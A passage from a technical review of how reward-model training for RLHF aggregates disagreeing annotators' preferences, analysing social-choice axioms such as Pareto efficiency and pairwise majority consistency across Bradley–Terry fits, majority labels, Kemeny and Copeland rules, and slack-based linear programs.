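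The theorems also don't cover embeddings trained along with the reward. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the violations extend to networks of any fixed depth and width on frozen embeddings, and to transformers with a fixed architecture, if the parameters are suitably bounded. Finally, the proofs set no minimum for δ, so the misordered responses may be almost indistinguishable.

### A guarantee from evenly spread comparisons

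With linear rewards, an annotator's preference between two responses depends only on the direction of the difference between their embeddings. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore extend Pareto efficiency from pairs of responses to directions. The learned reward must increase in any direction that every annotator prefers, even if no comparison in the data points that way, so the axiom also covers unseen responses. Whenever the annotators agree on some direction, the axiom is equivalent to requiring θ to be a mixture of their parameter vectors with nonnegative weights.

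They proved that every θ that minimizes the loss satisfies this axiom under the following conditions:

- The annotators' rewards and the learned reward are linear in a fixed embedding.
- The comparisons cover all directions uniformly, and every annotator judges all of them without error.
- Every difference between two compared embeddings has the same length. (Random lengths also work if they are bounded and their distribution is the same for every direction and annotator.)
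- The loss is convex, nondecreasing, bounded below and differentiable, with a positive slope at zero.
- At least two annotators have parameter vectors that point in different directions.

The proof uses symmetry. Because the data look the same from every angle, an annotator's total penalty depends only on the length of θ and its angle to that annotator's vector, and a smaller angle means a smaller penalty. Now suppose θ gives a negative reward to a direction x, of length 1, that every annotator prefers. Reflecting θ produces

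θ′ = θ − 2(θ · x)x,

which has the same length. For an annotator with vector v, v · θ′ exceeds v · θ by −2(θ · x)(v · x), which is positive. The reflection therefore brings θ closer in angle to every annotator's vector and reduces every penalty, so θ was not optimal. (Hollender and Kraiczy reach the same conclusion by stretching θ and adding a multiple of x. They rule out θ = 0 separately.)

For Bradley–Terry, setting the derivative of the loss to zero shows that the optimal θ points in the direction of the average of the annotators' vectors, after each is scaled to length 1. In the six-response example of the previous section, uniform data would turn θ from about (0.74, 0.02) to the direction (0.47, 0.88), which ranks c′ above c, as everyone prefers.

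### Why PMC still fails

When more than half the annotators share one parameter vector, they form the majority on every comparison. PMC then requires θ to point exactly along their vector, but the Bradley–Terry average usually lies between the groups' vectors. In the example, it points 17 degrees away from the majority's vector and contradicts the majority on about 9.5% of directions.

Hollender and Kraiczy proved that PMC fails under uniform data for every strictly convex loss that meets the other conditions. They start with two equal groups whose vectors are perpendicular, so by symmetry the optimum is halfway between them. Giving one group a tiny majority barely moves the optimum, but PMC requires it to jump to that group's vector.

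They question whether PMC is desirable here. If one group grew from 49% to 51% of the annotators, PMC would turn the reward by 90 degrees, while the Bradley–Terry optimum would turn by about 2 degrees. The smaller turn seems more sensible for a developer who wants to compromise between the groups.

### How uneven real comparisons are

Uniformly distributed comparison directions do not guarantee Pareto efficiency if the comparisons vary in length. Hollender and Kraiczy, who completed their proof with GPT-6, give a counterexample in which the comparison lengths trace an ellipse. The annotators form two groups of nearly equal size with almost opposite vectors, so they all agree only on a narrow range of directions. A longer comparison produces the same reward gap with a smaller θ, which tilts the optimum towards the ellipse's shorter axis. As a result, the reward contradicts the annotators'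 unanimous preference in part of that range.

A developer can equalize the lengths by dividing each difference by its length before computing the loss. This fixes the smaller version of the worked example, with responses a, b, c and c′. The Bradley–Terry optimum moves from about (0.58, 0.24) to about (0.21, 2.10), which ranks c′ above c, because the difference in the unanimous comparison is no longer tiny. Uneven directions can still reverse this ranking. For example, c′ would fall below c again if every disputed comparison appeared 200 times for each appearance of the unanimous one.

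Real comparisons differ greatly in the distance between the embeddings of the two responses. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Distance Distracts* that a comparison's effect on a linear reward head is the prediction error multiplied by this distance. They found the smallest distances on the reasoning questions in RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. A pair of answers to such a question may consist of a correct program and a nearly identical one with a bug, so people who understand the code would probably agree on which is better. A linear fit can sacrifice a unanimous preference under these conditions.

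Xie and colleagues' method, NormBT, gives a comparison less weight the farther apart its two embeddings are. Across two language models and two training sets, it raised accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points, and average accuracy by 1.2 to 1.7. Xie and colleagues did not test for violations of unanimity. NormBT changes the weight of each penalty but leaves the length inside the predicted probability, so it doesn't meet the theorem's condition, and the violation in the ellipse example would remain.

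The evidence about directions is less direct. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the differences between the embeddings of chosen and rejected responses in 550,000 comparisons. In a Gemma model with embeddings of 2,048 numbers, the direction of greatest variation predicted 73.5% of RewardBench preferences, about as many as a trained reward head. Combining more than 100 directions brought little further benefit. This suggests that the differences are concentrated in relatively few directions, although the paper doesn't report how much of the variation those directions contain. The model had already been trained as a reward model, which may have increased the concentration.

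Pareto efficiency can hold even when the data vary unevenly. Stretching uniform, equal-length data along some axes preserves the guarantee, because a linear reward can undo the stretch. Rescaling the stretched data to equal lengths would break the symmetry and could create a violation.

Nothing suggests that real datasets meet the theorem's conditions, even after stretching, and no finite dataset covers every direction. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would be enough. They suggest checking whether the normalized differences are spread unevenly across directions, then reweighting comparisons or collecting more. They also ask whether an embedding space has any natural standard of evenness. Without one, a developer who rebalances the data is also choosing which disagreements count most.

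### What a more detailed representation changes

A more detailed embedding lets a reward model distinguish more responses, but it also exposes more disagreements that one reward can't reconcile. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, measure both effects. Let p be the share of annotators who prefer one response to another, and let p̃ be the average of p over all pairs that look the same to the embedding. The excess loss is the amount by which a reward's Bradley–Terry loss exceeds the loss from predicting every p exactly. Dong and colleagues proved that it equals

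average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ σ(reward difference)).

They call the first term the embedding loss, which arises when the embedding merges responses that annotators treat differently. The second, the agreement cost, arises when no single reward can reproduce the win rates. Majority cycles cause it, but consistent majorities can too, as in the earlier example of two pooled populations.

In the simplest example, three responses form the two-thirds majority cycle described earlier. If an embedding merges two of them, every average win rate is 50%. A constant reward matches those averages, so all of the excess loss, about 0.057 per comparison, is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three responses, there is no embedding loss, but the best reward is still constant, so the same 0.057 is agreement cost.

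Their main theorem gives a lower bound for the excess loss:

excess loss ≥ 2e + ½ℓ²C.

The term e is the average squared gap between p and p̃. C is the weighted frequency of three-response cycles in which every majority is at least ½ + δ. The factor ℓ is log[(1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)]. The theorem assumes that the reward never predicts a more lopsided result than p̃. If an embedding gains detail and loses none, e cannot rise and a lower bound on C cannot fall. Dong and colleagues extend the bound to DPO, but their published version replaces 2e with 8e, which is too large. For example, if the embedding turns 60:40 splits into 50:50, the embedding loss is about 0.020, but 8e is 0.08.

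They tested the trade-off on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot dialogues. As the embedding's dimension grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension. But if a richer embedding keeps all the information in a simpler one, every reward built on the simpler one is still available, so the lowest achievable loss on the same data can't rise. The intermediate minimum therefore doesn't show that extra detail makes the best possible reward worse, and it must have another cause, such as incomplete optimization.

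Dong and colleagues also considered training the embedding and reward together while repeatedly shifting the responses towards those with high rewards. They proved that neither e nor the frequency of cycles is guaranteed to fall, and that the process can settle only when the reward is constant on the data. In a ten-round synthetic experiment, the total excess loss rose. Unlike standard RLHF, their process has no penalty for drifting from a reference policy.

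A high agreement cost is compatible with Pareto efficiency, because the guarantee for unrestricted rewards holds even when the win rates contain cycles.

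## Training on majority labels

Spreading the comparisons evenly can protect unanimous preferences, but it doesn't restore PMC. To restore it, a developer can replace the votes of annotators who judged the same pair with one label for the response that most of them preferred, then fit the reward as before. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments already use majority labels and treat the size of the majority as noise. Training on these labels satisfies all three majority axioms and preserves Pareto efficiency when rewards are unrestricted, but with linear rewards it restores only PMC, not Pareto efficiency.

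### From Borda scores to Copeland scores

Let M(a ≻ b) be 1 if more than half the annotators prefer a to b, and 0 if fewer than half do. The method that Xiao and colleagues call Copeland RLHF minimizes

L_maj(r) = − Σ M(a ≻ b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all ordered pairs.

This is the Bradley–Terry loss with M in place of the vote share P. The proof of the Borda theorem requires only that P(a ≻ b) and P(b ≻ a) add up to 1, and M has the same property when there are no ties. At a finite minimum,

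Σ M(a ≻ b) = Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)), summed over all b other than a.

The left side is now the number of majority contests that a wins, which is its Copeland score. Adding ½ to the right side makes it the same increasing function of the reward for every response. The fit therefore ranks responses by Copeland score if every pair has a label.

Xiao and colleagues proved that this ranking satisfies Pareto efficiency, majority consistency, Condorcet consistency and PMC when every annotator ranks all m responses. A Condorcet winner wins m − 1 contests and every other response loses at least one, so the Condorcet winner comes first. Majority consistency follows. For PMC, if the majorities form a ranking, its responses win m − 1, m − 2, …, 0 contests, and sorting by these scores reproduces the ranking. For Pareto efficiency, suppose everyone prefers a to b. Anyone who prefers b to some x must also prefer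 a to x, so a beats every response that b beats. It also beats b, so it has at least one more win than b and ranks higher.

With an even number of annotators, two responses can tie. Xiao and colleagues let the developer break ties arbitrarily, but this can violate Pareto efficiency. Suppose one annotator ranks four responses a, b, x, y and another ranks them x, y, a, b. Both prefer a to b, but a and b each tie with x and y. If the developer breaks these ties against a and in favor of b, then b wins two contests and a wins only one. Counting a tie as half a win for each side avoids the problem and preserves the proof.

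In the five-annotator profile, where three annotators rank the responses a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a, the majority labels favor a over b, a over c and b over c. The Copeland scores are 2, 1 and 0, so a now comes first. But these labels form a ranking, as a single annotator's would, so no finite rewards fit them best without a penalty on squared rewards. With a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of squared rewards, the rewards of a, b and c are 1.76, 0 and −1.76 at λ = 0.1, and 3.39, 0 and −3.39 at λ = 0.01. The developer's choice of λ therefore determines the gaps between rewards. Five annotators who all ranked the responses a, b, c would produce the same rewards.

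Majority cycles always produce ties in the Copeland ranking, because all m scores can differ only if they are m − 1, m − 2, …, 0, and then the majorities form a ranking without a cycle. In the earlier profile of 23 voters, the fit to individual votes ranked the candidates C, B, A. Under majority labels, each wins one contest, so all three receive the same reward and further training leaves the reference policy unchanged.

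### Linear rewards: PMC holds, Pareto efficiency fails

Ge and colleagues proved that majority labels also restore PMC for linear rewards. Their theorem covers any nondecreasing penalty ℓ, convex or not, that can fall below ℓ(0). Suppose some θ produces the majority ranking. Multiplying θ by ever larger numbers widens every reward gap in the direction of its label, so every penalty approaches its lower limit. Any other ranking contradicts at least one label, and the penalty for that label is at least ℓ(0).

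Hollender and Kraiczy attribute the original failure to opposing votes, which limit the length of θ. Majority labels remove those votes. In the earlier six-response example, θ = (t, t) satisfies every label, so the fit ranks c′ above c, as everyone prefers, once θ is long enough. With ε = 0.01, the Bradley–Terry fit to the majority labels still ranks c′ below c if the length of θ can't exceed 5, but ranks them correctly if the limit is 7. Weight decay can therefore bring the violation back by keeping θ short.

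Ge and colleagues also proved that, with linear rewards, every C1 rule fails Pareto efficiency. A C1 rule uses the winner of each majority contest but ignores the margin. Minimizing the majority loss is a C1 rule if the developer breaks ties consistently, so it fails too. The failure comes from the restriction to linear rewards, because Copeland's rule, which is also C1, satisfies Pareto efficiency in ordinary voting.

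The proof uses nine responses with four features. Responses 1 to 4 each lie at distance 1 from the origin along a different axis, and each has an opposite on the other side of the origin. The ninth response, s, is at (1/5, 1/5, 1/5, 1/5). The majorities are as follows:

- s beats every other response.
- Responses 1 to 4 beat all the opposites.
- 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1.
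- Among the opposites, these last results are reversed.

No linear reward can rank s first, for the same reason as in Ge and colleagues' earlier example with seven responses. So some response ranks above s whatever θ the rule returns.

For each response that might rank above s, Ge and colleagues give a profile of five annotators in which everyone prefers s to that response. Each annotator ranks one of responses 1 to 4 first, s second, the other three next, and the opposites last. The table shows how the annotators order responses 1 to 4.

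| Response the rule ranks above s | Profile in which all five annotators prefer s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2134, 3124, 3241, 4123, 4123 |
| 2 | 1234, 1234, 3241, 3241, 4123 |
| 3 | 1234, 1234, 2341, 2341, 4123 |
| 4 | 1234, 1234, 2413, 2413, 3412 |

All four profiles have exactly the majorities listed above, so a C1 rule must return the same ranking for all of them. If that ranking puts response 1 above s, it agrees with the two annotators in the second profile who rank response 1 first. But in the first profile every annotator prefers s to response 1, so the ranking overrules a unanimous preference. If the rule instead puts one of the opposites above s, it violates Pareto efficiency in every profile.

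The majorities in this proof contain a cycle (1, 2, 3, 4, 1), although Ge and colleagues' main text describes them as forming an infeasible ranking. The argument needs only that s can't come first.

Nasipuri and colleagues give a general test for whether a linear reward can satisfy a set of labels. For each label, the test subtracts the loser's feature vector from the winner's. A linear reward can satisfy all the labels if and only if no set of these differences, multiplied by positive weights, adds up to zero. In Ge and colleagues' example, the differences add up to zero with a weight of 3 on s over response 1, 2 on s over each of responses 2, 3 and 4, and 1 on s over the opposite of response 1. A linear reward can always satisfy labels without a cycle if the number of responses is at most one more than the number of features and the features have no special alignment.

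A C1 rule that satisfied Pareto efficiency would also satisfy PMC. When the majorities form a feasible ranking, the rule's input is the same as if every annotator had submitted that ranking, so Pareto efficiency would require the rule to return it. But no C1 rule satisfies Pareto efficiency for linear rewards, so a developer who wants both axioms needs more information than the majority labels, such as which preferences are unanimous.

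### Smooth losses for Kemeny and Copeland

To train on majority labels, developers must first group the votes on each pair. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) proposes losses that use one vote at a time and are intended to reproduce particular voting rules. In the table, Δ is the reward of the response the annotator chose minus the reward of the one they rejected. The constants τ, k and λ are positive.

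| Loss | Penalty for one vote | Intended rule | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Kemeny | σ(−Δ/τ) | Kemeny | τ → 0 |
| Soft Copeland | −tanh[k(σ(Δ/τ) − ½)] + (λ/2)Δ² | Copeland | k → ∞, then τ → 0 |

As τ approaches 0, the Soft Kemeny penalty approaches 1 for each vote that conflicts with the reward's ranking and 0 for each vote that matches it. The total penalty therefore approaches the number of conflicting votes, which Kemeny's rule minimizes. An and colleagues proved that if the best parameters converge as τ → 0, their limit gives a ranking with the fewest conflicting votes among those the reward class can produce.

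With unrestricted rewards and no penalty on their size, the loss leads to Kemeny's rule at any τ. The Soft Kemeny penalty for a vote is the probability that a ranking drawn from the Plackett–Luce model, with rewards divided by τ, contradicts that vote. The total loss is therefore the average number of disagreements between the votes and such a ranking. The Kemeny ranking has the fewest possible disagreements, and the loss approaches that minimum when the rewards follow the Kemeny ranking and the gaps between them grow. A small τ matters only when something keeps the rewards from growing.

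In this unrestricted setting, Soft Kemeny inherits Pareto efficiency and all three majority axioms from Kemeny's rule, but not independence of irrelevant alternatives. An and colleagues' summary table lists Soft Kemeny as satisfying the Condorcet criterion but failing majority consistency. These entries can't both be true in the same setting, because a majority's first choice is a Condorcet winner. The table also lists linear Kemeny as Pareto efficient, but in Ge and colleagues' example with 20 responses, all six annotators rank the same response first and linear Kemeny still puts another above it.

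Soft Copeland does not generally produce the Copeland ranking. An and colleagues proved that it favors the majority's choice when there is only one pair, but so does the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. They also proved that, with several responses, the tanh terms count the responses ranked below a given response minus those ranked above it. These are wins and losses in the learned ranking, and the theorem doesn't connect them to majorities among the annotators.

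The average loss over all votes shows which rule Soft Copeland approximates. Each pair contributes

−(2P(a ≻ b) − 1) · tanh[k(σ((r(a) − r(b))/τ) − ½)],

plus the squared term. A 99 to 1 majority therefore has 49 times the weight of a 51 to 49 majority, whereas Copeland's rule counts them equally. As k grows and λ shrinks, the best ranking is the one with the fewest disagreements, which is again Kemeny's. For the 23 voters, it is B, C, A, while Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie. Soft Copeland can still satisfy Pareto efficiency and the majority axioms in this limit, because Kemeny's rule satisfies them.

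When λ is large, the rewards stay close to zero, where the tanh term is almost linear, so the fit ranks responses by Borda score. Reducing λ in the five-annotator profile therefore eventually moves first place from b to a. The squared term also causes a problem for monotonicity. An and colleagues state that a vote for a over b increases a's lead whenever that lead is below k/(4τλ), which is 25 when k = τ = 1 and λ = 0.01. But if a already leads by 10, another vote for a reduces the lead, because the tanh term's upward pull is about 0.00004 and the squared term's downward pull is 0.1.

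An and colleagues tested the losses on synthetic comparisons of five, seven or nine responses, each with its own reward. Soft Copeland reliably found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable, but was erratic near ties. Soft Kemeny came closer to the Kemeny ranking than Bradley–Terry did. When the comparisons came from a mixture of groups, Soft Kemeny always put the Condorcet winner first, while Bradley–Terry often did not. Kemeny's and Copeland's rules pick the same winner whenever a Condorcet winner exists, so success in those cases doesn't show that Soft Copeland implements Copeland's rule.

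The Bradley–Terry results are also puzzling. An and colleagues report that the model's rankings were far from the Kemeny ranking even when each response had a single utility. If the chance of winning rises with the difference in utility, the Borda and Kemeny rankings are identical, so a fully trained Bradley–Terry model should match both. Sampling noise or incomplete training may explain the gap.

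The new losses could be harder to train with because they aren't convex. Under Soft Kemeny at τ = 0.1, the gradient from a pair that the reward misorders by 1 is about 5,500 times smaller than the gradient from a tied pair, so a badly misplaced response may stay misplaced. An and colleagues' theorems describe the best reward but don't show that training finds it. In *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du list certifying that a trained rule satisfies an axiom as an unsolved problem.

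### What majority labels cost

Majority labels don't record the size of the majority. In the earlier college-advice example, with an 80 to 20 split against mentioning the Pell Grant and β = 1, training on individual votes produced a model that mentioned the grant 20% of the time. With majority labels and λ = 0.1, the model mentions it 11% of the time, whether the split is 51 to 49, 80 to 20 or 99 to 1. Training on individual votes would give 49% for the 51 to 49 split and 1% for the 99 to 1 split. DPO has no separate penalty on rewards, so with a single majority label for this pair, its loss keeps falling as the probability of mentioning the grant approaches zero.

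The winner can still be a reasonable choice when the margins are discarded. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies voters who follow a Plackett–Luce model, with a parameter t that measures how strongly utility influences their votes. With many voters, the best possible total utility is at most t(1 + e^(−t))/(1 − e^(−t)) times the total utility of the Copeland winner. This bound is about 5.1 at t = 5 and doesn't grow with the number of candidates.

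A small sample can easily produce the wrong label. The table shows the probability that a random sample of annotators favors the response that most of the population rejects.

| Annotators per pair | 51% prefer a | 60% prefer a | 80% prefer a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | 40% | 20% |
| 3 | 49% | 35% | 10% |
| 5 | 48% | 32% | 6% |
| 11 | 47% | 25% | 1% |
| 101 | 42% | 2% | under 0.1% |

One changed vote can flip a label, and several labels can flip together. Suppose 60% of a population rank the responses a, b, c and 40% rank them b, c, a. If the developer asks five random people to rank all three, there is a 32% chance that most of them belong to the smaller group. The majority labels then rank a last, although 60% of the population rank it first. Training on the individual votes would rank a last in only 9% of samples, but it would usually rank b first, as in the original example.

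Using more annotators per pair reduces these errors but costs more. With one annotation per pair, the majority label is that annotation, so Copeland RLHF is the same as ordinary RLHF. Xiao and colleagues say their method's main limitation is that it needs many more annotators and much more data.

Training on majority labels also violates separability, which the Bradley–Terry fit to individual votes satisfies when rewards are unrestricted and every pair has equally many comparisons. Ge and colleagues give an example with seven responses and two groups of annotators. In the first group, of five people, a wins five majority contests and b wins four. In the second, of three people, a wins six and b wins five. Both groups therefore rank a first, but when the developer combines their votes, b wins all six of its contests and a wins only five. In the first group, b beat a by 4 to 1, but the group's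 Copeland scores don't reflect the size of that margin.

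## Imposing the axioms as constraints

Majority labels don't distinguish unanimous preferences from other majority preferences, so they can't guarantee that a linear reward will respect the unanimous ones. Ge and colleagues therefore impose the unanimous preferences as a constraint. Their rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto, allows only linear rewards that agree with every unanimous preference. Among those, it chooses one whose ranking follows the Copeland ranking most closely, starting from the top.

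### Filling the ranking from the top

The rule starts by listing every pair on which all annotators agree. For first place, it tries the responses in order of Copeland score and takes the first one that some feasible ranking can put on top without contradicting a listed pair. It then fixes that choice, fills second place in the same way, and continues to the bottom. By assumption, each annotator's own ranking is feasible. That ranking also agrees with every unanimous preference, so a suitable ranking always exists.

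Each test is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Here the numbers are the entries of θ, and the inequalities are

θ · (x(a) − x(b)) ≥ 1

for every pair in which a must rank above b. These pairs include the unanimous ones and those that fix the places already filled. The response under test must also rank above every response that has no place yet. The 1 is arbitrary, since multiplying θ by a large enough number turns any positive gaps into gaps of at least 1. The program therefore has a solution exactly when a suitable ranking exists.

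With m responses, the rule tests at most m for first place, m − 1 for second, and so on, so it solves at most m(m + 1)/2 programs. That is 28 programs for seven responses, but more than eight billion for the 130,000 responses that InstructGPT's contractors ranked.

In the earlier example with seven responses, s wins every majority contest, but no linear reward can rank it first. The other six responses lie in opposite directions along three axes. Call the positive ones 1, 2 and 3. Suppose the three annotators' rankings begin 1, s, 2, 3; 2, s, 1, 3; and 3, s, 1, 2. Response 1 has the second-highest Copeland score and a linear reward can rank it first, so the rule ranks it first and s second. The final ranking matches the first annotator's and contradicts only one majority, the two annotators who prefer s to 1.

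### Why it satisfies four axioms

The rule satisfies Pareto efficiency because every program includes the unanimous preferences as constraints. It also satisfies pairwise majority consistency (PMC). If the majority preferences form a feasible ranking, that ranking is also the Copeland ranking and agrees with every unanimous preference, so the rule can fill each place with the response that has the next-highest Copeland score.

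For majority consistency, suppose more than half the annotators rank a first. Then a has the highest Copeland score, and any of those annotators' rankings shows that a can come first.

The rule also satisfies winner monotonicity. Suppose it ranks a first, and one annotator then moves a up. The Copeland score of a can't fall and no other response's score can rise, so no response newly overtakes a in score. The change can add unanimous preferences for a over other responses, but it can't remove any existing constraint, because no response was unanimously preferred to a. Responses that couldn't come first before still can't, and every ranking with a on top remains available. The rule therefore still ranks a first.

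### What the guarantees leave out

Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto fails separability. In the previous section's example, two groups produced the same Copeland ranking, but merging them moved b above a. If each of the seven responses has its own feature, every ranking is feasible, so the rule behaves the same way.

The rule also depends on knowing which preferences are unanimous. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating this from a sample, but such estimates are unreliable. A preference shared by 90% of a population will look unanimous in a random sample of five people 59% of the time. If 20 annotators agree on a pair but each mislabels it 5% of the time, they will look unanimous only 36% of the time.

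Hollender and Kraiczy argue that axioms should also hold for comparisons outside the training data, which this rule doesn't guarantee. Suppose a majority ranks the three original responses from the worked example, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), in the order a, b, c. Both θ = (1, 1) and θ = (1, 0) produce this ranking, and the rule doesn't favor either. But θ = (1, 0) gives the new response c′ = (−ε, 2ε) a negative reward, and so ranks it below c, even though all the annotators prefer c′.

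### Kemeny's rule with linear rewards

Linear Kemeny satisfies PMC but not Pareto efficiency. It also satisfies separability, because it returns the feasible ranking with the fewest disagreements with the annotators. If one ranking has the fewest disagreements with each of two groups of annotators, it also has the fewest with both groups combined.

Ge and colleagues' example with 20 responses and six annotators shows how the rule overrules a unanimous preference. The responses have seven features. Responses 1 and 2 form one group, and the other 18 form six groups of three. The order within each group depends on which of two entries of θ is larger. To rank every group as most annotators do, θ would have to satisfy

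θ₁ > θ₂ > θ₃ > θ₄ > θ₅ > θ₆ > θ₇ > θ₁,

which is impossible. At least one group must therefore be in reverse order.

All six annotators prefer response 1 to response 2, so reversing that pair adds six disagreements. In each group of three, five annotators have one order and the sixth has the opposite order. Reversing a group reverses three pairs, each of which adds a net four disagreements, for a total of 12. Reversing the unanimous pair adds fewer disagreements, so linear Kemeny reverses it. Linear Kemeny also fails majority consistency, since everyone ranks response 1 first.

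Requiring agreement with unanimous preferences fixes this example but violates separability. The constrained rule must now reverse one of the groups of three, which produces the ranking of one of the six annotators. If it breaks the tie in favor of the first annotator, it returns that annotator's ranking. It returns the same ranking for a second profile, in which two annotators submit that ranking and a third prefers response 2 to response 1 but ranks all the groups of three in the usual order. When the two profiles are merged, however, the preference for response 1 over response 2 is no longer unanimous. Reversing responses 1 and 2 adds a net seven disagreements, while every alternative adds at least nine, so the rule puts response 2 first although eight of the nine annotators rank response 1 first.

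Ge and colleagues also describe leximax plurality, which fills the places in the ranking according to how many annotators rank each response first. The table compares the four rules. Separability here means that if two profiles yield the same complete ranking, merging them also yields that ranking.

| Rule | Pareto | PMC | Majority consistency | Winner monotonicity | Separability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
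| Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Linear Kemeny | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Linear Kemeny subject to Pareto | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Leximax plurality | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Both Kemeny rules satisfy winner monotonicity because moving the winning response up in one annotator's ranking improves the scores of rankings that put it first at least as much as the scores of any others.

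### A simulation against Bradley–Terry

Rawat also tested leximax Copeland subject to Pareto in the simulation of the six-response example, in which every annotator prefers c′ to c. The answers were noisy, so an annotator whose rewards for two responses differed by 0.01 chose the better one only 62% of the time. Rawat drew between 5 and 2,000 comparisons of each pair.

The Bradley–Terry violation rates rose to 100% with more data, but leximax Copeland never violated Pareto efficiency, and it satisfied PMC in every run once there were 100 comparisons per pair. With five comparisons per pair, the sample majority would favor c over c′ about 28% of the time, so the simulation must have given the rule the unanimous pair in advance. The Pareto result is therefore not evidence that the rule can identify unanimity on its own.

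The PMC result is more informative because the linear restriction corrected some of the noise. Only about 52% of answers favor a over its near-copy a′, so even a sample of 100 comparisons often favors a′. But a linear reward that puts a′ above a must also put b above a′, so the rule never ranks a′ first, even when a′ has the highest estimated Copeland score.

With 2,000 comparisons per pair, both rules ranked response a first, so the minority gained nothing at the top of the ranking. Response a gives minority annotators a reward of −2, their lowest for any of the six responses. Any rule that satisfies majority consistency would also rank it first, because 60% of the population does.

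### Allowing rewards to deviate from linearity

Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto can fail to return anything if the annotators' rankings aren't feasible, because no linear reward may agree with all their unanimous preferences. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each response its own correction, or slack, z(a). The reward becomes

r(a) = θ · x(a) + z(a).

The program minimizes the total slack, Σ|z(a)|, while requiring r(a) − r(b) ≥ η for every pair in which the axioms rank a above b. The developer chooses the positive margin η. Each entry of θ must lie between −1 and 1, which fixes the scale of the rewards.

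The program enforces all the majorities unless they contain a cycle, in which case it must drop some. Dropping every majority constraint would preserve Pareto efficiency, but a cycle among the other responses could then leave a Condorcet winner unprotected. Nasipuri and colleagues instead order the responses by the number of majority contests they lose, fewest first, and drop only the majorities that contradict this order.

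When no contests are tied, ordering by losses gives the Copeland ranking, which puts a Condorcet winner first and agrees with every unanimous preference. Ordering by losses keeps both properties when there are ties, so the reward with slack satisfies Pareto efficiency and all three majority axioms. The choice of majorities to drop can still be arbitrary. In the earlier profile of 23 voters, each response loses one contest, and a tie-break could discard the largest majority, the 15 voters who prefer C to A.

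This method needs one linear program instead of up to m(m + 1)/2, and it has a solution for every profile of rankings.

### How much slack the axioms require

With θ set to zero, the slacks alone can satisfy the constraints. Spacing the slacks of m responses evenly, η apart and centered on zero, gives a total absolute slack of η⌊m²/4⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. For four responses, the slacks are 1.5η, 0.5η, −0.5η and −1.5η, and their absolute values add up to 4η. The minimum total is therefore never more than η⌊m²/4⌋.

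Nasipuri and colleagues show that this bound is tight to within a factor of two. They place m responses so close together that no allowed θ can separate any two by more than η/2, and have all annotators submit the same ranking. The slack must then add at least η/2 between each response and the next, for a total of at least (η/2)⌊m²/4⌋.

These bounds scale with η, so a small total doesn't by itself mean that the preferences are nearly linear. Positive slack doesn't prove that the required ranking is infeasible, either. In the six-response example with ε = 0.01, a and a′ differ by only 0.01 in one feature, so no allowed θ separates them by more than 0.01. The program returns θ = (1, 1), the majority's vector, without slack when η = 0.01, but requires slack when η = 0.02, although the ranking is the same.

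### Only the linear part can score new responses

A reward model must generalize to new responses, as Halpern and colleagues stress. But new responses have only features and no slack, so a developer can deploy only the linear part of the reward, θ. The axioms hold for the reward with slack, but the linear part alone may violate them.

Minimizing slack can select a poor θ. In one of Nasipuri and colleagues' examples, four responses have a single feature, with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and the only annotator ranks them −1, −2, 60, −3. With η = 1, the program returns θ ≈ −0.016 and a total slack of 3.03. On its own, this θ misorders four of the six pairs, while any positive θ would misorder only two.

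Their next program therefore also penalizes mistakes by the linear part. It minimizes

Σ|z(a)| + λ Σ max(0, η − θ · (x(a) − x(b))),

where the second sum covers the required pairs and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With λ = 30, it returns a positive θ in the four-response example, and the total slack rises to 4.95. In general, the total can't exceed (η + Δ√d)⌊m²/4⌋ however large λ is, where d is the number of features and Δ is the greatest distance between the feature vectors in a required pair.

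The new term measures how far each gap falls short of η. Counting the misordered pairs would be closer to the aim, and Nasipuri and colleagues prove that a version that uses a count and a large enough λ minimizes the number of pairs whose gap falls short of η. But that version is an integer program, which is much harder to solve.

The added term is a hinge loss on majority labels. More generally, the required pairs depend only on who wins each majority contest, so the linear part is the output of a C1 rule. By Ge and colleagues' theorem about such rules, the linear part must violate Pareto efficiency for some profiles, even when a linear reward could respect every unanimous preference. Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto avoids this violation.

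### Results on the Machine Deliberation data

Nasipuri and colleagues tested the linear parts on simulated rankings and on data that Google DeepMind collected for its Habermas Machine, a system that helps groups find common ground. The real data contain 2,710 questions, and five people ranked four AI-written statements for each. In the main test, each trial used 500 questions, and a text-embedding model represented each statement with 768 features. The table shows the percentage of required pairs that each reward misordered, and the percentage for unanimous pairs alone. "Penalized" is the program with the added hinge loss. Rows with fewer features use compressed embeddings.

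| Questions | Features | Penalized, all pairs | Bradley–Terry, all pairs | Penalized, unanimous | Bradley–Terry, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 27.95% | 31.30% | 13.69% | 14.93% |
| 100 | 100 | 14.51% | 23.37% | 5.91% | 5.70% |
| 500 | 150 | 23.48% | 25.71% | 9.26% | 8.34% |
| 500 | 500 | 13.31% | 20.50% | 5.07% | 3.34% |
| 500 | 768 | 1.39% | 17.51% | 0.44% | 2.24% |

The reported 16.12% reduction in violations comes from the last row and is a difference in percentage points (17.51 minus 1.39). Minimizing slack without the penalty did almost as well, with 1.59% of pairs misordered. In simulations with 11 annotators, 50 responses and 25 features, the penalized program again had the fewest violations, and its lead over Bradley–Terry grew as the annotators disagreed more.

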